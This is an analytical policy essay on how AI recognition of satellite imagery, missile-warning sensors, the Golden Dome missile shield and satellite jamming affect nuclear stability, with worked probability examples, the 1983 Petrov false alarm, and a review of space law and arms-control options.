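To test its reconnaissance system, a country could place its own vehicles in the open, hide some of them and photograph them with its own satellites. The images should pass through the normal links, software and analysts, and the analysts should not know which images belong to the test. One team should try to hide the vehicles with no knowledge of the model, another with a substitute model and a third with full access to the real one. Each pattern designed to fool the model should be compared with an ordinary camouflage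 net and a random pattern of the same size. Neither field test of aerial patches included this comparison. The test should also include some sites, seasons and satellites that were not in the model's training data.

The test would also have to be large. If the three sensors in the earlier example fail independently, all three should miss the same launcher about once in 1,000 attempts. With the common cause, that should happen about 11 times. After 300 attempts, the expected numbers are 0.3 and 3.2, and chance could easily hide the difference. If one launcher were photographed daily and cloud spoiled half the optical images, collecting 1,000 usable attempts would take five and a half years. Ten launchers at widely separated sites could provide them in about seven months. Ten parked side by side would be much less useful, because they share the same weather and light.

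The testers should report false alarms as well as misses, how often the monitors gave a warning, and what the satellite and the analysts did next. They could publish those rates without revealing the patterns that worked. The cyber exercises on Deloitte's satellite show that an operator can safely attack its own spacecraft, but they covered intrusions into the satellite, not objects hidden on the ground. No public test with hidden objects exists, though armed forces may have run one in secret.

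## Missile warning and the survival of nuclear forces

A country can deter a nuclear attack if its enemies believe it could still strike back. It can hide some of its weapons so that they survive, or launch its weapons after its sensors detect incoming missiles but before the warheads land. Better reconnaissance makes weapons harder to hide, and launching early is more dangerous when the warning is unreliable.

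### Why mobile missiles may be getting easier to find

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks, which can leave their bases in a crisis and keep moving. Satellites used to pass over too seldom to follow them, but they now pass more often. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) reported in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that Planet's 21 SkySat satellites could photograph a place six times a day on average, and that the company planned to reach 30.

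An attacker who wants to destroy every target in one strike needs radar, because cameras need daylight and a clear sky, which coincide for only about 30 per cent of hours over land. Using weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, Fetter and Sankaran found that satellite cameras could have photographed all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

Radar satellites used to cost too much. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that covering an area 75 per cent of the time would take 88 large satellites, at about $1 billion each. ICEYE's small satellites cost $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much area per orbit as a large one. Surveying the same total area would therefore take some 8,800 small satellites and cost $44 billion to $88 billion. The saving would be at most about half, less than the price of a single satellite suggests. Starlink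 already has more than 10,000 satellites, so a network of this size is possible.

Tracking launchers by satellite involves searching so many images that it depends on recognition models. The US military has funded research into software that looks for signs of an imminent missile launch in North Korea and elsewhere. Even without continuous tracking, an attacker who thinks war is coming and sees launchers in satellite images preparing to leave their base has a reason to strike before they scatter.

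### How deception and mobility restore concealment

In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. According to Fetter and Sankaran, even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished that lorry from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. This disguise is the reverse of a decoy, since the weapon imitates something harmless. A better AI model would not help if nothing in the image revealed the missile.

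Persistent surveillance would weaken the disguise, because software could follow each lorry from the gate of a missile base. But the tracking would have to be continuous. Whenever several lorries entered the same tunnel or covered depot, identifying which one came out would be guesswork.

Ordinary errors also add up. Fetter and Sankaran describe a model that mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers but still produces about 100 false targets for each real one. That ratio implies a million other vehicles per launcher, which fits a search of a whole country. If the attacker already knew that ten launchers were in a region with 20,000 lorries, the same model would produce only two false targets. The side hiding its launchers therefore gains most by spreading them among heavy traffic.

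Even a correct detection of a mobile launcher soon goes out of date. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h could by then be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,250 square km. The area to search is smaller if the launcher keeps to roads, and satellites might update the missile's target in flight, but those updates require working communication links when the other side has most reason to jam them.

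The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real defences, because the defender has good reason to keep its best decoys and jammers out of peacetime exercises. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers needed to make eleven software changes before Patriot worked against these missiles. Fetter and Sankaran point out that there would be no time for such corrections in a nuclear war.

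Submarines are much safer than missile trucks. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 cm, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots, a submarine leaves no detectable waves. Fetter and Sankaran also considered future magnetic sensors with a range of 5 km. American missile submarines can hide in almost 300 million square km of ocean, and scanning that area once a day would take about 10,000 drones carrying these sensors and flying without pause. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate even if satellites found all its trucks. North Korea relies mainly on land-based missiles and has no such reserve.

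### Finding fifty launchers

Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of knowing where each one is. If the chances are independent, the probability of locating all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent. On average five launchers remain unlocated, and each could carry a weapon able to destroy a city. To have a 90 per cent chance of locating all 50, the attacker would need to find each one with a probability of 99.8 per cent.

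An attacker may also fail to destroy some of the launchers it locates. If it destroys 90 per cent of them, each launcher in the force has a 19 per cent chance of surviving, and the average number of survivors rises to 9.5.

The assumption of independence may not hold, because launchers share weather, terrain and camouflage, and one recognition model may search for all of them. In the extreme case, where the attacker finds either all or none, the average number unlocated is still five, but the chance of finding all 50 rises from 0.5 per cent to 90 per cent. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the whole force survives. Shared errors therefore make both complete success and complete failure of a first strike more likely.

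### Whether fragile recognition calms a crisis

A first strike should be less attractive when AI-driven satellite reconnaissance cannot reliably recognize launchers. A leader who knows that about five launchers have not been found, and that nets or snow may have hidden more, has little reason to attack.

But this holds only if the leader knows how unreliable the system is. The confidence of the US Air Force's experimental missile detector far exceeded its accuracy, and a much smaller error would mislead a leader about the 50 launchers. If officials believe they have a 99.8 per cent chance of finding each one and the true figure is 90 per cent, they will expect a 90 per cent chance of finding all 50 when the real chance is 0.5 per cent. They cannot discover the mistake by searching the enemy's territory, because they have no list of the launchers the search missed.

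The country whose launchers are being hunted knows even less about the model. It may assume the worst and send its launchers out early, give local commanders authority to fire, or build more missiles. *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies, 2026), a report on expert webinars, gives two examples of experts overestimating American capabilities. In 2016 and 2017 prominent Chinese experts argued that an American radar in South Korea could tell warheads from decoys on China's long-range missiles. Others simulated Starlink satellites intercepting hundreds of those missiles, but most foreign experts dismissed the analysis. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) attributes much of the nuclear tension between China and the United States to widening gaps in perception.

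Fragile recognition is therefore calming if both sides know it is fragile, but it becomes dangerous if either believes the system works. Secrecy makes that mistaken belief more likely, because the attacker hides how its model works and the defender hides how it would fool the model. A country could publish its own system's failures to reassure the other side, but this would also help the other side exploit them.

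### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then signalled four more launches. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

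He reported a false alarm. He later told journalists that he had thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he had not fully trusted the new satellite system. Ground radars showed nothing, though they could not have seen missiles so soon after launch. He was uncertain of his decision until the missiles' expected arrival time had passed.

Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds. The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's hot exhaust would stand out against black space. That night the Sun, the satellite and the clouds lined up so that the reflections reached the sensor, and the software classified them as launches. It was an early case of a recognition system failing under conditions its designers had not prepared it for.

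The five reports came from one sensor observing one set of clouds, so they did not independently confirm one another, although they appeared to. Petrov gave them less weight than the software did because he also considered what an American attack would look like. A modern model could include a rule to dismiss reports of small attacks, but an enemy might begin with a handful of missiles aimed at the capital, and the model would then miss the attack.

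The Petrov incident shows that a false warning can reach a point where only a person's judgement keeps it from going further. We can't conclude that Petrov alone prevented a war, because he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the report.

### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is p, and the chance of a false alarm is f. If the sensor never misses a real attack and both numbers are small, the probability that an alarm is real is approximately

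p / (p + f)

If the probability of an attack on a given day (p) is one in a million and the probability of a false alarm (f) is one in 10,000, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. The sensor gives a false alarm only about once in 27 years, but attacks are 100 times rarer than that.

If a second sensor has the same false-alarm rate and fails independently, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both is then real about 99 per cent of the time. But if the second sensor repeats the first one's error one time in ten (a common-cause failure), an alarm from both is real only about 9 per cent of the time. The last column shows a crisis in which the chance of attack has risen to one in 1,000 a day.

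| Sensors that give the alarm | Chance of a false alarm per day | Alarm is real, normal times | Alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| Two, independent | 1 in 100 million | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two, second repeats one error in ten | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99% |

These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody can measure the daily chance of nuclear war. The last column shows why a crisis is so dangerous. People who already expect an attack have reason to believe an alarm they would otherwise dismiss. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, as both sides move forces and jam each other's sensors. If a single sensor's false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to one in 1,000, its alarms would be real only half the time.

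The United States normally seeks to confirm a missile warning with a physically different kind of sensor. Infrared satellites detect a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, while ground radars detect the missile itself once it rises above their horizon. Cloud reflections would not cause a false alarm on radar. Merging the two kinds of data in one program before an officer saw either would make them less independent, because a weak infrared alarm could lead the program to classify a doubtful radar echo as a warhead. Keeping the data separate has little drawback, but waiting for the radar takes minutes out of a total flight of about half an hour for a missile from another continent and much less for one from a nearby submarine.

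A loss of warning is harder to interpret than the missing images described earlier. Suppose that an enemy would always blind the satellites before attacking, and that faults cause a similar blackout once a year. The chance that a blackout means an attack would then be about one in 2,700 on an ordinary day and 27 per cent in the crisis. A commander who learned that software had shut the sensor down after a false reading would be much less alarmed, so a warning satellite needs to report both that it has stopped working and why.

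### The change of American warning satellites

The United States is replacing its missile warning satellites and rebuilding the software behind them. The oldest series, the Defense Support Program, began in 1970 and grew to 23 satellites in high orbit. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* on 1 October that the Space Force had retired the last two after an exercise in early September. A newer series, the Space-Based Infrared System, watches from geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits.

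The first launch of its planned successor, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, slipped to 2026, after GAO had long warned of a delay of at least a year (Albon, 2025, *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*). The low-orbit network is still incomplete. In October SpaceX was preparing another attempt to launch the fourth batch of Tranche 1, a group of 21 data-relay satellites (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *SpaceX to make another attempt to launch 21 data satellites*).

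The move to low orbit should make the missile warning system harder to disable. An enemy might blind a few large satellites in high orbit, but would have to disable many small ones in low orbit, and the United States could launch replacements. Satellites in low orbit are also closer to their targets, so they can better track hypersonic gliders, which are much dimmer than a rocket's exhaust. Fetter and Sankaran consider such networks stabilising for these reasons.

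More satellites also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of Tranche 1's 28 tracking satellites gave an independent false alarm once in 10,000 days, the network would give one about once a year. Requiring two satellites to agree would help much less if both had the same design and software and were looking at the same clouds. Keeping some satellites of another type in high orbit would therefore be useful even after the low-orbit network is complete.

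A satellite in low orbit can observe a launch site for only minutes, so the network has to pass each missile track from one satellite to the next. Clock errors or jammed links could interrupt a track or make one missile appear as two. For decades, people monitored a few slow-changing images from high orbit, but combining dozens of moving views quickly enough to be useful requires software.

### Golden Dome and the 30-second decision

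Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States. His executive order of January 2025 calls for interceptors in orbit that would hit enemy missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). Earlier American homeland defences aimed to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, but Golden Dome also aims to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. Senators doubt that it will work, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that it could cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).

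A missile in its boost phase is bright and has not yet released any decoys, but the phase lasts only about two to four minutes. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach the missile in time. The physicist Frederick Lamb, in *The "Golden Dome"*, calculates that defending the continental United States against one solid-fuel missile would take 4,000 interceptors if the system had 30 seconds to assess the launch. Defending against ten missiles fired together would take 40,000.

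More time to decide would require even more interceptors. If another 30 seconds cut an interceptor's flying time from 120 to 90 seconds, the area it could reach at constant speed would shrink by 44 per cent, and the network would need about 78 per cent more interceptors. The design therefore creates pressure to save money by letting software decide, which Lamb warns would raise the risk of firing by mistake.

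A satellite launch also begins with a bright rocket. The experts in Ayala Arboleda and Sooi's report recommended that countries and companies give better notice of launches, so that the system does not shoot at a space rocket or a missile test. Better notice would help in peacetime, but in a crisis an enemy might announce an attack as a satellite launch. According to an article in the same issue of the Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies, a vice president of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton played down the danger of mistakes by AI-enabled interceptors, saying that if one destroyed a climate satellite, the government could buy the owner another. Compensation would not settle the matter if the interceptor had hit a Russian rocket.

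### How a weak shield could still matter

Lamb and Grego (2025) write in *Golden Dome* that no American system has yet demonstrated that it can stop even one intercontinental warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. The launcher example partly explains why Russia and China worry about such a shield anyway.

According to Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, a version of Golden Dome costing about $185 billion could in theory stop five missiles fired together in their boost phase, but would achieve little against 50. If an attacker first destroyed every launcher it had located, five would remain on average. The chance that five or fewer remain, few enough for the shield to stop, is about 62 per cent, while the chance that none remains is 0.5 per cent. On paper, the shield could therefore make a first strike look more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

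The result holds only if the interceptors are perfect and the attacker destroys every launcher it locates. If it destroys only 90 per cent of them, the figure falls from 62 to 7 per cent. No sensible leader should start a nuclear war on the basis of either figure, but a Chinese planner has to consider what an American leader might believe. To that planner, surveillance and missile defence each look more threatening when the other improves.

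Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that adversaries will respond to what the proposed missile shield might become, whether or not it works. Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited how many it deploys. Vladimir Putin had already presented new delivery systems in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted such defences. Lair and colleagues add that Russia and China could both easily obtain effective countermeasures.

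Supporters of Golden Dome reply that the arms race is already under way. Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, point out that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and that Russia is fielding new nuclear weapons. They think that neither country wants balance and that the United States should seek superiority. Payne (2025), in *Why Does America Need Golden Dome?*, dismisses Russian and Chinese criticism as "agitprop" because both countries have pursued missile shields of their own.

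The record supports Swope and Dalton on timing, since much of the Chinese and Russian build-up came before Golden Dome, but it does not rule out a further effect from the shield. Their argument also does not address Lamb's concern about a 30-second decision, because a mistaken interception would be just as dangerous whoever had started the arms race.

The two sides also mean different things by stability. In CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025), Heather Williams lists several definitions, including that each side can retaliate after a first strike and that neither has an incentive to escalate or engage in an arms race. A shield that made Russia less confident that it could retaliate would be destabilising under the first definition, but Swope and Dalton would count that as an American advantage. Williams said she could not judge Golden Dome because she didn't know what it was.

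A limited defence leaves more room for agreement. According to Fox News' *Lawmaker describes Golden Dome testing rollout in key US territory*, Tom Karako, also of CSIS, argues that interceptors in space would deter small nuclear attacks by forcing an enemy to fire more missiles. But Ayala Arboleda and Sooi note that an enemy might fire a few missiles to show resolve precisely because it expected the shield to stop most of them.

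The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes defending a short list of sites, including those that command nuclear forces. A president who knew that the means of ordering retaliation would probably survive would feel less pressure to act on an uncertain alarm. Golden Dome's official aims also seemed to be narrowing by October 2026, judging by the headline of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

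Defending command sites is the most promising version, because it addresses the false-alarm problem directly and does not require a decision within 30 seconds. Interceptors near the sites could wait until the warheads approached. Russia and China would still have to believe the defence would stay small, which is why some of the experts in Ayala Arboleda and Sooi's report wanted predictable limits like those in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Such limits would be easier to check for ground-based interceptors at known sites than for thousands of armed satellites whose software could change overnight.

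## How interference with satellites could escalate, and which rules apply

Jamming is usually temporary and seldom kills anyone directly, but it could still start or widen a war if the victim took it for the first move in a larger attack. An accident could have the same effect.

### A fault taken for an attack

Suppose a software error stops a reconnaissance satellite from transmitting, and its controllers find that a foreign satellite has been close by for weeks. In peacetime, they would spend days studying the last readings to find the cause. In a crisis, their commanders might decide within the hour that an attack had begun and jam the other side's satellites in reply. The other side would see the jamming as an unprovoked attack and respond to it.

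Chance alone can produce such coincidences. If a country has 100 satellites that each suffer one unexplained fault a year, and foreign satellites are close to five of them at any time, about five faults a year will happen while a foreign satellite is nearby.

*Space Threat Assessment 2024*, a CSIS survey (Swope, Bingen and colleagues, 2024), describes two Russian satellites that stay near Western communications satellites for long periods. Two other Russian satellites, which may have tested weapons technology, exploded in 2020 and 2023, years after their missions had apparently ended. Observers suspected the same propulsion-tank problem in both. If one had exploded beside an American satellite during a crisis, Russia would have struggled to convince others that it was an accident.

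The table gives the survey's ratings of how well a victim can identify the attacker.

| Method | Identifying the attacker |
|---|---|
| Missile fired from the ground | Possible from the launch site |
| Weapon on another satellite | Possible if somebody has tracked its orbit |
| Jamming or spoofing | Moderately easy, depending on the method |
| Laser or microwave beam | Difficult |
| Cyberattack | Difficult or uncertain |

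A poisoned recognition model could be harder still to trace, because its operators may not notice that anything is wrong.

However, no publicly known satellite failure has led to retaliation. Satellite operators deal with faults all the time and normally assume that a problem is a fault until they find evidence otherwise. This habit is a good safeguard, but like scepticism about a missile alarm, it will be weakest in a crisis.

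### Satellites that serve conventional and nuclear forces

American warning satellites detect short-range missiles fired at bases in the Middle East as well as long-range nuclear ones. The US military's most jam-resistant communications satellites carry both battlefield messages and orders to nuclear forces.

In a conventional war, an enemy might dazzle a US missile-warning satellite to help its short-range missiles get past local defences. The United States would also lose some of its ability to detect nuclear launches and could not tell whether the enemy intended this. It might put its nuclear forces on alert as a precaution, which the enemy would detect and might mistake for preparation for a first strike.

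The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 lists attacks on warning and nuclear command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear reply. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 does the same for attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond. Neither document specifies whether a few minutes of jamming would count as such an attack.

These threats are also the best reason to doubt this path is likely, because an enemy that wants to keep a war conventional has a strong reason to leave such satellites alone. It can often jam ground terminals near the battlefield instead. But uplink jamming and lasers affect the satellite itself, and an attacker may not know all of its functions.

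Using separate satellites for nuclear and conventional missions, as the United States plans to do for communications, would reduce the confusion, because nobody could mistake an attack on a purely nuclear satellite for a battlefield measure. But separation would also show an enemy planning a first strike which satellites to hit.

### Striking before the satellites go blind

An army that depends on satellites to find its targets may fear losing them more than it fears starting a war. If it sees the enemy moving jammers forward and steering satellites towards its own, it may expect to lose its satellites within hours and attack while it still knows where the targets are. The enemy can foresee this and so has a reason to blind the satellites even earlier.

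The pressure to strike first depends on how much the army would lose by waiting. Suppose it would lose 40 units in a war it starts, 100 in a war that begins with its satellites blinded, and nothing if there is peace. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the average loss from waiting is 100 × p, so striking first looks better whenever p is above 40 per cent. If spare satellites, aircraft and other sensors cut the loss from being blinded to 50, p would have to exceed 80 per cent. Having these backups therefore makes a crisis safer, even if the army never uses them.

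There is some evidence that states already see each other's reconnaissance satellites as urgent targets. According to the news site TWZ, Space Force general Gregory Gagnon cited China's remote-sensing satellites as a main reason the United States needs to be able to attack in space.

At the CSIS panel in May 2026, Clayton Swope suggested a possible tripwire in low orbit, which is a satellite that shares another's orbital plane. Moving between planes takes a great deal of fuel. Turning an orbit by 10° at 7.6 km per second requires a change in velocity of

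2 × 7.6 × sin(5°) ≈ 1.3 km per second

which is more than most satellites can manage. One that is already in the same plane can reach its target cheaply. Swope thinks that an ordinary imaging or broadband satellite would have no reason to be there. But many imaging satellites choose similar orbits so that they pass over the ground at the same local time each day, so an alarm based on the plane alone would often be false.

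The case against this path to escalation is that a state rarely loses all its satellite coverage at once. An enemy has to jam or dazzle a large constellation satellite by satellite and place by place, and the satellites recover. A leader who strikes first also starts a war that might otherwise not have happened.

### Automated responses that outrun people

Suppose one country's bodyguard satellite is programmed to jam any craft that comes too close, and another country's inspection satellite is programmed to treat jamming as an attack and signal nearby satellites for support. A navigation error brings the two close together. Each program follows its rules, and by the time operators on the ground notice, several satellites are jamming one another, though nobody ordered it.

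The clearest real example is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones share index down by about 1,000 points within minutes, before it recovered most of the loss. Exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades, but no comparable authority could step in between two hostile armed forces.

Most encounters in orbit are much slower than share trading. A satellite approaching at 1 m per second from 10 km away takes almost three hours to arrive, which leaves time to consult a person. There is no public evidence that any country has authorised a satellite weapon to fire without human approval. The danger of escalation before a person can intervene is greater for electronic and cyber responses, which take effect almost at once, and for head-on encounters in low orbit, where two satellites can close a 1,000 km gap in just over a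 minute. It is greatest for boost-phase missile defence, whose design leaves only seconds to decide.

### Whether routine interference stays routine

Swope and colleagues found in 2024 that jamming, spoofing, cyberattacks and unfriendly approaches to satellites had become common and rarely led to retaliation. No country had responded with more than words to interference with satellite navigation. Russian hackers took 45,000 satellite modems offline at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and Israel openly acknowledged interfering with satellite navigation at the start of its campaign in Gaza.

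They do not find this reassuring, and compare it to the period before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* disaster, when managers grew used to unsafe practices because none had yet ended in disaster. Some of the calm was also luck. In September 2023, GPS spoofing nearly led a private aircraft into Iranian airspace, in an area where Iranian units had reportedly threatened to shoot down intruders. Countries have also shown restraint mainly in peacetime or when they were outside the fighting, whereas Ukraine bombs Russian jammers when it finds them.

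We can infer little from the finding about missile-warning or nuclear-command satellites. If 300 incidents pass without escalation, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of escalation is below about 1 per cent per incident, but only for incidents of the same kind. The hundreds of known cases involve navigation receivers, commercial links and close approaches, and the public record contains no case in which one nuclear power blinded another's warning satellite during a crisis. US and Russian doctrines suggest that such a case would be different. A planner would be wrong to assume that an enemy who tolerated GPS jamming would also tolerate the blinding of a warning satellite.

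### Weapons already in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the Space Force "now has on-orbit space control weapons" for defending American forces. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) describes this as the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement yet that it operates offensive weapons in space, and reports that Meink said he had chosen the words deliberately. He did not disclose whether the weapons physically destroy their targets or work by other means (Aviation Week, *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says*, 2026).

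The next day General Douglas Schiess, the new head of the Space Force, said "it was time" to admit that the US has weapons in orbit, citing Russian and Chinese advances (Novelly, 2026, *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*).

China then tested its own weapon in late October, trying to hit a missile launched from Earth with a projectile fired from a satellite, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on three anonymous sources. It is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile. An earlier Reuters story, The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026), reported that the test created no debris.

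The interceptor test shows how hard it is to determine a satellite's purpose from the outside. Chinese state media had described Shiyan-33, the satellite that reportedly launched the interceptor, as a satellite for experiments on the space environment (Trevithick, 2026, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*). American officials also regard the interceptor as a threat to satellites, since a weapon that can hit a missile may be able to hit a spacecraft. China could raise the same concern about the orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome.

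### Openness, destruction or restraint

Advocates of openness argue that a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. In 2025, CSIS suggested on these grounds that the United States reveal more of its counterspace weapons, though not all (Defense Daily, *CSIS Suggests Deterrence Value of Disclosing More U.S. Counterspace Systems*). The Space Force gave the same reason for announcing that it has weapons in orbit (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*).

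But Meink told adversaries that they were under threat without saying what the weapons could do or what would trigger their use, so adversaries may plan for the worst. According to Novelly (2026), in *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals*, experts warned that the admission could lead China and Russia to act more openly themselves. The October test seems to support their warning, but Shiyan-33 had been in orbit since March, so China must have been preparing well before the announcement.

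General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, wants destructive weapons as well as jammers. He said in August that his priorities included countering large constellations in low orbit, according to Breaking Defense (2026). TWZ quotes him as saying the weapons had to be "credible" and "acknowledged", so he also favours openness about having them. His view is close to Stone's, that jamming alone cannot win control of space.

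Large constellations are a poor target for weapons that break satellites apart, because of the debris. China's destruction of one weather satellite in 2007 created 3,519 tracked pieces, of which 2,670 were still in orbit in 2024, according to Swope and colleagues. If destroying each of 100 satellites created as much debris, the total would be about 350,000 pieces. Smaller satellites in lower orbits would leave fewer pieces, and those would fall out of orbit sooner.

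After Meink's speech, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space and said China opposed any arms race there, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). Chinese state media warned of a global arms race, The Straits Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026) reports. The Chinese test followed six weeks later. When reporters asked about it in December, the ministry repeated its opposition to space weapons but did not directly answer about China's own, according to RBC-Ukraine's *МЗС Китаю зробило заяву щодо гонки озброєнь на орбіті*.

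China's conduct is a reason to distrust its promises, but not to reject restraint. Restraint is easiest to defend where a breach would be visible and harm everyone. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and dozens of countries have supported the idea. Anyone with a good radar can check such a pledge by looking for debris. A ban on all weapons in orbit would be much harder to check, as Shiyan-33 shows.

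### What the law says about jamming and spoofing

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and bans bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies (Simonen, Ayala Arboleda and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies*). It does not ban ordinary interceptors or jammers in orbit. A nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit would break the treaty, and Whiting told the Senate that Russia is pursuing one.

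Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law in space, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Article IX requires a state to consult other states before any activity that it expects to interfere harmfully with theirs. A military that consulted before jamming a satellite would lose the element of surprise.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has more specific rules. They prohibit harmful interference, which includes seriously degrading or repeatedly interrupting a lawful radio service, and they ban false or misleading signals. On paper, these rules cover both jamming and spoofing. But under the ITU's constitution, states are free to run their military radio installations and need only prevent harmful interference "so far as possible". The ITU also cannot punish violators, so when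 one of its boards called on Russia in 2024 to stop interference with European countries' satellites, it could do little more.

Jamming one satellite from another is neither clearly allowed nor clearly banned. Burke (2023), in *Is Military Space-Based Jamming Normal?*, writes that current rules prohibit it only when it is harmful. Chinese military researchers believed such jamming was common among space powers and said they had built an experimental satellite to practise it. Britain warned the UN that even experiments of this kind could cause misunderstanding and unintended escalation.

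Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict also applies. It defines an attack as an act of violence, and lawyers disagree about whether jamming with only temporary effects qualifies. If it does, the attacker must aim at a military objective and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commercial satellite that carries military traffic can be a lawful target, but the attacker would still have to consider the harm to ambulances and airliners that use the same signal.

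Spoofing is often lawful in war because the law permits ruses such as decoys and false information. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection. Imitating an enemy radar to mislead a reconnaissance satellite is a ruse. Broadcasting a hospital ship's identification signal to lure an enemy vessel into an ambush and sink it would be perfidy.

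None of these rules mentions AI. A state remains responsible for a jammer whose software picks the wrong channel, just as if an operator had picked it. The rules do not specify how thoroughly the state must test the software, whether a person must approve each transmission, or how a commander should judge the civilian harm from a system that chooses its own frequencies. Many states must review new weapons for legality before using them, but a model that keeps learning may behave differently after the review.

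### The UN talks

States have discussed an arms race in space at the UN since 1978 and still cannot agree on what a space weapon is, according to Simonen and colleagues. Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space in 2008 and again in 2014, without success.

The current forum, a working group that runs from 2025 to 2028, replaced two earlier groups. It meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year and is supposed to produce recommendations, according to a UN text in nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026). Its second year ended with very little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense story. Jessica West of the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares said the opposing sides seemed to be living in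 two different worlds.

States have issued political statements on AI in nuclear command but have not agreed a treaty. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions on nuclear use, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These statements do not settle how much a leader may rely on software that interprets the satellite data behind such a decision.

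### Notification and hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1988 they also agreed to announce long-range missile tests in advance, an agreement that Russia has continued. Similar notices could cover close approaches between satellites, as well as failures near another country's spacecraft.

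Other countries can use telescopes and radar to check whether a satellite manoeuvre matches its notice and to spot unannounced ones. They cannot see a software update or a jammer that has not yet transmitted. A notice also has to reach the right people. In 1995 Norway announced the launch of a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who briefly took the rocket for a possible American missile.

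A hotline could help with the first escalation path, because a government could ask whether the other side was responsible before it retaliated. Each side can check that the line works by sending regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow do, but these tests cannot guarantee that anyone will answer in a crisis, or answer truthfully. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline also needs a cable route, because interference with satellites could cut off a line that relies on them alone.

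### A promise to leave warning satellites alone

In Cold War arms control agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, contained such a promise and expired in February 2026. A new pledge could protect missile-warning satellites directly, even without an agreement on warhead numbers.

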